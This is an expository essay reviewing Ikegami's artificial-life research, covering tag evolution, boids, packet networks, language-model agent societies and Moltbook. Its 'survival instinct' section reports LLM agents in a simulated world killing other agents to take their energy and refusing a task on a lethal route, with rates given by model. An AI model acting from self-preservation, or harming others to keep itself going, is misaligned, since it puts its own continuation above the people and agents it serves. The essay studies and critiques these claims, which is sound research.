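They interpret a shift of meaning as speciation, the emergence of a new species, and would count a continuing series of such shifts as evidence of open-ended evolution. But by this point in the paper they treat the tag as part of a genotype, as in 2015, rather than as a species. Speciation also normally splits one population into two, while a tag whose meaning shifts remains a single tag. Their comparison with pre-adaptation, in which a trait acquires a new function, fits better. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew.

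Ikegami also co-edited the special issue in which the study appeared. In the issue's introduction, *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) sorted the field into four categories. Three had appeared in some form in an earlier list: interesting new kinds of entities and interactions, the evolution of evolvability, and major transitions, in which formerly separate individuals become parts of a larger one. The fourth, "semantic evolution", was new, and they credited the idea to the tagging study. Their second example of it was a patent study in which the keywords describing an industry changed in meaning and importance.

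Packard and colleagues suggested that the new category might be only a special case of the first, with words as the entities, and noted that people had produced both examples. They asked whether something similar happens without language, for instance when a molecule's function changes with its chemical surroundings. If it does, the category would describe something about evolution in general. They gave no example, and they did not agree on how best to categorise open-ended evolution.

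### Who is evolving?

Ikegami and colleagues argue that the users and the service evolve together. A new tag gives people a new idea of what to photograph, and the photos change what others want to post, which leads to more tags. On their account, no single user plans the result. They add that technology has also evolved in an open-ended way without a Darwinian process, with people in the loop throughout. This is a fair answer to the objection that tags have no life of their own because people coin them, since the argument treats people as part of what evolves.

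The evidence for that loop shows people changing the tags but not the tags changing people. Ikegami and colleagues cite a distinction between novelty, which only has to be new, and innovation, which has to succeed, and they admit that they had not managed to measure any advantage to the community. The photographs could help test whether the tags affected what people did. If the popularity of "#cactus" led people to buy cacti, rather than just label the ones they already had, more cacti should appear in the background of photos without the tag.

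### Half a million boids

*Life as an emergent phenomenon* (Ikegami, Mototake, Kobori and colleagues, 2017) discussed the tagging data alongside a simulation of flocking. It proposed that "a large group with a special structure can become the mother of emergence." The group intended the simulation to show the effects of size and the web data to show those of structure.

A boid is a simulated bird, devised by the computer scientist Craig Reynolds. It moves towards the average position of its neighbours, away from any that are too close, and in their average direction. Maruyama, Saito and colleagues, in *Dynamic Organization of Flocking Behaviors in a Large Scale Boids Model*, a follow-up from Ikegami's laboratory, give the model in full. At each step a boid at position x with velocity v changes its velocity by

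Δv = 0.008 (x̄ − x) + 0.002 Σ (x − xⱼ)/|x − xⱼ| + 0.06 (v̄ − v)

where x̄ and v̄ are the neighbours' average position and velocity, and the sum runs over the boids that are too close. Neighbours count only if they are within 0.05 units and roughly ahead. The program also keeps each boid's speed between a minimum and a maximum.

The simulations ranged from 2,048 boids to 524,288, always at the same density. If the boids were spread evenly, a sphere of radius 0.05 would hold eight or nine of them in both the smallest and largest runs, so no boid has direct information about the total number. Yet above roughly 10,000 boids, Maruyama and colleagues found qualitatively different behaviour. Flocks formed, organised themselves and collapsed in more varied ways, and dense balls and long strings appeared side by side and interacted. The main fluctuations were in density in large flocks and in velocity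 in small ones. The group also found fast boids on the surface of large, slow flocks, and boids seemed to be escaping from these flocks in strings.

Maruyama and colleagues say a flock is hard to define because its members change and flocks merge and divide, so these results depend partly on the program the researchers used to sort boids into flocks. More boids at the same density also need more room. The space for 2,048 boids is a cube half a unit across, which a boid at top speed crosses in 100 steps, and a boid that leaves on one side comes back on the other. A long string between two large balls may be missing from the small runs because it would not fit. The boids' range of speeds mattered as well as the size of the run. *Emergence of Superorganisms in a Large Scale Boids Model* (2019) reports that large flocks began to interact as units of their own when the researchers varied this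 range.

### Similar users and new tags

The "special structure" came from RoomClip. Oka and Ikegami took the 1,493 users with at least 100 posts, used the same divergence to compare their tag use, and linked the most similar users until the network had about 1% of all possible links. It had a densely linked core and a periphery of users with one or two links. In *A Mechanism of Collective Intelligence and Evolution*, Ikegami (2017) picked out cliques of three, four and five users in the core, groups in which every user is linked to every other. Larger cliques tended to coin new tags at a higher rate, and other people used those tags more, though he wrote that the result needed further checking.

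Ikegami inferred that a network of similar people helps generate ideas. He connected this with the biologist Stuart Kauffman's "adjacent possible", the set of new things one step away from what already exists. In a keynote with the same title as the 2017 paper *Life as an Emergent Phenomenon*, he also argued that an excessive flow of information and material can become a source of innovation.

The 2019 study complicates this. Ikegami and colleagues counted only tags that more than 100 other users had adopted, and found that users in the core created relatively few of them, while the productive users were on the periphery. They reconciled this with the earlier result by concluding that both the periphery and the larger cliques are creative. That may be so, but isolated people whose tags catch on are a very different source of novelty from a close group of like-minded users.

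Another problem is that the links connect users with similar tags, who may never have come across each other. Oka and Ikegami's best answer is a second network, built from the "likes" users gave each other, in which larger cliques again produced more tags. Likes are at least a form of contact, but very active users will give more likes, receive more and coin more tags regardless of the network's effect. Comparing users who post equally often would help to remove this effect of activity.

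### From flocks to the web

Boids follow fixed rules, whereas people on RoomClip learn, get bored and copy others, so an effect of size in boids is only a weak reason to expect one on the web. Ikegami and colleagues compare the figure of 10,000 boids to Dunbar's number, a limit on the size of human communities set by people's mental capacity. The comparison gives their argument little support, because Dunbar's number is the size above which a community becomes hard to hold together, not one above which something new begins, as in the boids.

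Other studies offer better support. Maruyama and colleagues cite research in which honeybees changed their behaviour with colony size and fish sensed their surroundings differently in schools of different sizes. Witkowski and Ikegami (2019), in *How to Make Swarms Open-Ended*, simulated swarms whose agents evolve instead of following fixed rules, and found that greater size and complexity pushed the system towards transitions in innovation. This result answers the objection about fixed rules, but not the one about people.

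The evidence for a critical size on RoomClip is thin. Activity jumped in 2013 without a matching jump in users, so Ikegami concluded that size could not be the whole explanation. Oka and Ikegami call the critical size a hypothesis, and RoomClip's growth cannot be rerun at different sizes as a boids simulation can. A more promising idea comes from Ikegami's analysis of likes, in which the tendency of one like to lead to others grew towards the point where likes would multiply without limit. A site could reach that point at almost any size if its users changed how they respond to each other. As with the posts, though, a shared daily routine could produce a pattern that looks like feedback.

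### Packets

In *Dynamic Homeostasis in Packet Switching Networks*, Oka, Abe and Ikegami studied the machinery of the Internet, without users. They simulated 30 computers in a line, each sending small packets of data to the computer at the mirror-image position, so all the traffic crossed the middle. The senders followed a standard Internet rule: they sent more packets at once while acknowledgements kept coming back and halved the number when a packet went missing. Every 100 seconds the researchers added ten seconds of extra traffic, 99 times in all. Between 98% and 100% of packets arrived, with or without the extra traffic, while the senders' behaviour went from steady to periodic to chaotic as the load rose. The researchers call this homeostasis of the system as opposed to its components, because the whole keeps working while the parts leave their steady state. They compare it to the way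 people who wear glasses that turn the world upside down begin to see normally again within about a week.

As the researchers acknowledge, engineers designed the sending rule to keep the flow stable, so the stability is no surprise. Their bolder claim is that the network illustrates Ashby's law, with a growing variety of internal states absorbing the disturbances. They cut each run into 1,000 ten-second windows and counted the different states. Once the senders were active about 40% of the time, the count typically reached 1,000, so no state recurred. This shows that the behaviour was irregular, but not that the irregularity helped. In all 30 streams of traffic, more states went with more lost packets. *Dynamic Homeostasis in Packet Switching Network* (Oka, Abe and Ikegami, 2015), a shorter account, measured throughput by the speed of delivery. When the load was high, more states went with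 lower throughput by that measure, although the total number of packets delivered kept rising. To show that variety protects the network, the researchers would have to restrict the senders to a few sending rates and find that the extra traffic then did more damage.

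## Deep learning and language-model agents

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on very large amounts of data. In 2014, Ikegami and Oka saw it as sharing interests with the study of massive data flows. By 2021, Ikegami was more concerned with how neural networks differ from living things. Ikegami (2021) argued in *生命理論としての認知科学* (roughly, "Cognitive science as a theory of living systems") that an ordinary neural network compresses its input into a "latent space" with fewer dimensions, whereas a living thing perceives an object without compressing it.

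### Contraction and subtraction

Ikegami took the terms "contraction" and "subtraction" from the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux. Contraction compresses what a creature perceives into a smaller representation, while subtraction selects part of an excess without changing what it selects. A network contracts photographs of faces when it reduces them to a few numbers, such as the angle of the head and the width of the smile. Someone who looks at one face in a crowd and ignores the rest is subtracting. Contraction can be useful. Ikegami notes that a grammar appears in the latent space if the input is language, and a simple predicting machine if it is a time series.

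He explored the difference with Alter3, an android with 43 air-powered actuators that imitates human poses. In his view, interaction with a person can keep such a robot from contracting, and so can its inability to learn, which leads it to rewrite its own memories.

Alter3 does not seem to avoid contraction. To imitate what it sees, it reduces a camera image of many thousands of values to a pose defined by 43 actuator settings, which compresses the image heavily. The Mind Time Machine also compressed its images, shrinking each one to a ten-by-ten grid. Rewriting a memory can keep changing it, but cannot recover detail lost from the original scene.

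The philosopher Shigeru Taguchi, one of six commentators in the same journal issue, gave a reading that partly meets this objection. In *〈外〉と〈内〉の切断と接続* (roughly, "Cutting and connecting outside and inside"), Taguchi (2021) took the argument to be that living things do contract, but that encounters with external reality keep disrupting the process. On this reading, Alter3 could compress images as long as something interrupted it. But Taguchi also observed that Ikegami says living things "vividly experience" the disruption, an idea that does not seem to be in Meillassoux. The argument depends heavily on this addition, because a dropped connection also interrupts a computer's processing, and nobody thinks that makes the computer alive.

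The AI researcher Hideyuki Nakashima thought the description was backwards. In *Commentary on Cognitive science as a theory of living systems*, Nakashima (2021) preferred the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's concept of the Umwelt, the world as a particular animal perceives it. Uexküll's best-known example is the tick, which responds to little more than the smell, warmth and touch of a mammal. The tick has no excess to subtract from, because the excess exists only for an observer who knows what the tick is missing. Nakashima also suggested that ALife produces the fast, automatic intelligence that survival requires, and AI the slow, deliberate kind.

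The roboticist Jun Tani (2021) was less critical. In his comment on Ikegami's article, he related the argument to his own robot experiments. He read Ikegami as glimpsing life at the moment when a contraction collapses.

In his reply, *Life in Massive Data Flow*, Ikegami (2021) argued that massive data flows, ALife and automated scientists matter because they could remove human cognitive biases from cognitive science. An automated scientist might notice patterns that people find unintuitive, but the most likely candidates today are language models, which learn from human writing and may well pick up the same biases. His group's experiments with language models have a similar problem.

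### A robot run by many modules

A language-model agent is a large language model that has memory, tools or a body and can act over many steps. In *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (2025), Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, including Ikegami, built agents from many modules that run at once. Each module does one job, such as describing a camera image, and many use a language model to do it. The modules send each other text messages and share a memory that they can search by meaning, with no central program making them take turns. If one module stops, the rest can carry on. The design follows *The Society of Mind* by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which intelligence arises from many simple processes.

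The team gave Alter3 about twenty modules. Three of them, named Magi A, B and C, exchange messages so that the robot does more than react to its surroundings, much as the default mode was supposed to keep Twitter active without outside events. Another module writes the robot's autobiography from its twenty most recent memories, and another rewrites the prompts (standing instructions) of key modules.

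Alter3 then talked to visitors at the 2025 Architecture Biennale in Venice, in a roughly 14-hour experiment. When nobody was there, it adjusted its prompts and examined its hands. Nine modules switched themselves on and off according to the robot's memories and reports on its state. One passage of the autobiography mentions a man in a grey blazer and Magi B's suggestion to juggle flaming torches, which Alter3 rated "73 percent spectacle, 27 percent chaos."

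Maruyama and colleagues concluded that the system can exhibit properties traditionally associated with life, including self-regulation and the formation of an identity. They built Alter3 on the principle that a self emerges from memories rather than being given. Yet in a sample prompt, they tell a Magi module that it is part of a consciousness and that its personality is "very dark and pessimistic". In another prompt, they instruct the language model to deactivate any module the robot does not need. They therefore wrote some of the identity and self-regulation into the prompts.

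The demonstration shows that loosely connected modules can run a robot in public for many hours. The team does not report a run with the Magi modules silent or one in which a single model did all the work, and they would have needed one of these to show that interaction between the modules produced the robot's character.

In *Plantbot* (Masumori, Maruyama and colleagues, 2025), the group put a potted plant on a mobile robot and exhibited it twice in Tokyo. A language model turns readings from a soil sensor into sentences such as "I am thirsty", and other modules decide whether to move. In one exchange, the soil was dry and the robot moved off to look for moisture. Masumori and colleagues argue that the plant gives the machine a norm it would otherwise lack, the need to survive. But the sensor measures the soil, so a pot of dry earth with no plant would give the same reading. The norm could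 have come from the language model, which already contains the information that plants need water and is told in its prompt that it is part plant.

### Ten identical agents

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), Takata, Masumori and Ikegami asked whether agents would develop different personalities if nobody assigned them any. They scattered ten agents over a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. All ten used Llama 2 and started with no memories, so they differed only in name and position. At each step, each agent sent a message to any others within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation as its memory, and either moved one square or stayed put.

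Over 100 steps the agents developed different habits. Those that had met others often stayed where they were. The agents talked about caves, hills, trees and hidden treasure, although the grid was empty. One agent used the hashtag "#cooperation" in the first step, its neighbour adopted it, and so did a third agent that joined them later.

Takata and colleagues also gave each agent a 93-question Myers–Briggs personality test, which sorts people into 16 four-letter types. At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ. By the end, the agents had five different types, none of them INFJ or INTJ.

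The change is smaller than it looks, because the agents began near the midpoint on three of the test's four scales, where a few different answers could change a letter. Llama 2 also generated text partly at random, so two agents with the same history would still diverge.

The best evidence comes from further runs in which the researchers varied how far messages travelled, with ten runs at each distance. Agents that could exchange messages developed more types than agents that could not, but ENTJ was the most common type at every distance, even when no messages got through. The move away from INFJ therefore did not require conversation.

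The talk of treasure probably also had two sources. Each agent's messages became part of its neighbours' prompts, so an agent's position affected which words it picked up. But the idea that an empty field might hide treasure most likely came from adventure stories in the training text.

In a later study, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used a classic puzzle in which a bar is worth visiting only if no more than 60% of people go. Their 20 agents wanted to go without being told to, formed groups, and kept attendance slightly above the limit. They attributed this sociability largely to cultural preferences that the model had acquired in pre-training, when it learns from a huge body of text. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) notes that Takata and colleagues did not systematically compare the agents with mathematical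 baselines or vary the size of the model. Such comparisons would help show how much of the behaviour came from the agents acting as a group.

### A survival instinct?

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents compete for food. On a 30-by-30 grid, an agent uses 1 unit of energy to stay put, 2 to move and 150 to reproduce, and gains 50 from each food source. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can share energy, or kill others to take theirs. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

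In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. The researchers repeated it with one sentence added to the prompt to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north, and the only route to it crossed a lethal poison zone.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked, with the "game" sentence | Obeyed despite the poison |
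|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini always obeyed when the path was safe. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of the two-agent trials. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

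Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks the first empirical evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in such agents. They do not state the number of trials, but all the rates are multiples of one sixth, and the averages and spreads they give for sharing fit six trials per condition, which would make the 83% five out of six. If the "game" sentence made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would still appear about one time in twelve.

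They suggest that GPT-4o may have attacked out of a real instinct, since it mostly stopped when the situation was only a game. This change could equally mean that the model was following the kind of story the prompt set up.

In the prompt, the researchers tell agents that they can "die" and can "attack and kill" others. Preliminary runs with milder words for the attack gave similar results, but the researchers report no version of the prompt without the threat of death.

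Refusing to cross the poison need not be a survival instinct either, because an agent that cares only about the task has a good reason to stop if it expects to die on the way. The three models that always obeyed probably died before reaching the treasure, since they scored an average of 6.7 for progress north, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to training, in which language models learn to reproduce the reasoning about survival that is common in people's writing about decisions. This is the most plausible explanation, and it suggests that interaction between agents explains little of the behaviour in the two-agent trials, where a pair with no food had only about twenty steps together.

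Longer runs with up to 60 agents are better evidence of interaction. Groups around two separate patches of food sometimes moved in step, each in its own pattern, although agents heading for the same food would also line up without interacting. In another run, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially, which the researchers took as a sign of "intrinsic reproductive drives". But reproduction was on the list of actions, and a program choosing from that list at random would also multiply if food were plentiful. The researchers compared the agents' movements with a random walk but report no such comparison for reproduction.

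The paper ends by discussing alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend. Masumori and Ikegami argue that rules and training imposed from above need constant revision as society changes. They propose an "ecological" alternative, in which agents that share society's values gain resources and survive longer. This fits Ikegami's long-standing preference for unplanned order. But pressure to survive favors cooperation only as long as cheating doesn't work better, and in their own simulation scarcity led GPT-4o agents to kill others.

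### From single models to groups

In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) take a position close to Ikegami's without using the idea of massive data flow. They call an isolated language model an "inert artefact" and attribute lifelike properties to groups of agents that have lasting memories, share tools and can act without a prompt. They compare the agents to cells, which are complicated inside but matter to the organism mainly through their interactions.

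Unlike Ikegami's theory, theirs does not depend on an excess flow from outside. They also value these groups because researchers can read what the agents write to each other, which they cannot do with Ikegami's large models, although they warn that an agent's account of itself may be false. However, agents in such a group could write tools that others reuse and extend, which would change what the group can do. That would come closer to second-order self-organisation than the sensor network did.

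Najarro and colleagues also require that an emergent result hold when incidental details of the experiment change. GPT-4o's attacks do badly by this standard, because adding one sentence nearly removed them. The individuality study does better, since conversation increased the variety of types over repeated runs.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a much larger case. Agents post, comment and vote there as people do on Reddit, and Najarro and colleagues describe it as artificial life "in the wild". Ikegami does not discuss Moltbook in the work described above, so applying his theory to it goes beyond his claims. But it is an open system with many differing parts and a very large flow of data, as the theory requires.

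*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyzes 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents on Moltbook, collected up to 6 October. Much of the activity resembled that of people. A few posts attracted enormous discussions while most attracted little, and the rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as on Twitter. Voting differed from that on Reddit, where a discussion twice as long has about twice as many upvotes. On Moltbook it has only about 1.7 times as many.

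These similarities are weaker evidence of lifelike behaviour than they seem. De Marzo and colleagues point out that Moltbook works in the same way as Reddit, which makes the comparison possible, but the shared design could also produce some of the patterns. If a feed favours new and popular posts, old ones will lose attention whoever is reading. The number of active agents also peaked near 124,000 a week and then fell by more than 90%, a bad sign for a system that is supposed to sustain itself.

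Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether taking part in the network changed the agents. For each agent with at least ten posts, they compared the first half of its posts with the second. The posts changed little and did not become more like those of the rest of the network. Agents did not go on to write more like their highest-scoring posts, and shuffling the scores barely changed this result. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's next twenty posts more like it. The set of most influential agents changed from day to day.

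Li and colleagues concluded that scale and dense interaction are not enough to produce socialisation. This counts against Oka and Ikegami's expectation that autonomy will emerge in any medium as it becomes large and complex. The study dates from about three weeks after Moltbook opened, so slower changes could have come later. Li and colleagues also compared the agents with shuffled data rather than with people, whose posts might not change much in three weeks either.

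The two studies are compatible, because a population can have human-like statistics even if none of its members learns anything. The random Yule–Simon process, for example, also makes a few tags very popular. The second study matters more for Ikegami's theory, since a massive data flow is supposed to modify itself.

Researchers also disagree about how much of Moltbook is the agents' own doing. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes them as "not fully autonomous", because people write the files that set their beliefs, personalities and posting rules. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which reported that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, but they argue that there is too much activity for people to direct each interaction. That rules out people typing every comment, but not people running scripts. De Marzo and colleagues also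 had to exclude spam-flooded posts, which held about half of the comments they had stored, from their analysis.

Agents on Moltbook wake on a regular schedule, so *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats evenly spaced posts as autonomous and very irregular ones as a sign of human intervention. This method can detect someone stepping in to prompt an agent, but regular timing is a poor sign of autonomy, because a person sets the schedule and an agent that decided for itself when to post might well post irregularly.

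Oka and Ikegami regard bots on the web as part of the system, and the same reasoning would apply to these operators. It would not explain what the interaction adds. The individuality study suggests that this could be tested by running copies of the same agents with the same files, preventing them from seeing each other's posts, and comparing what they write.
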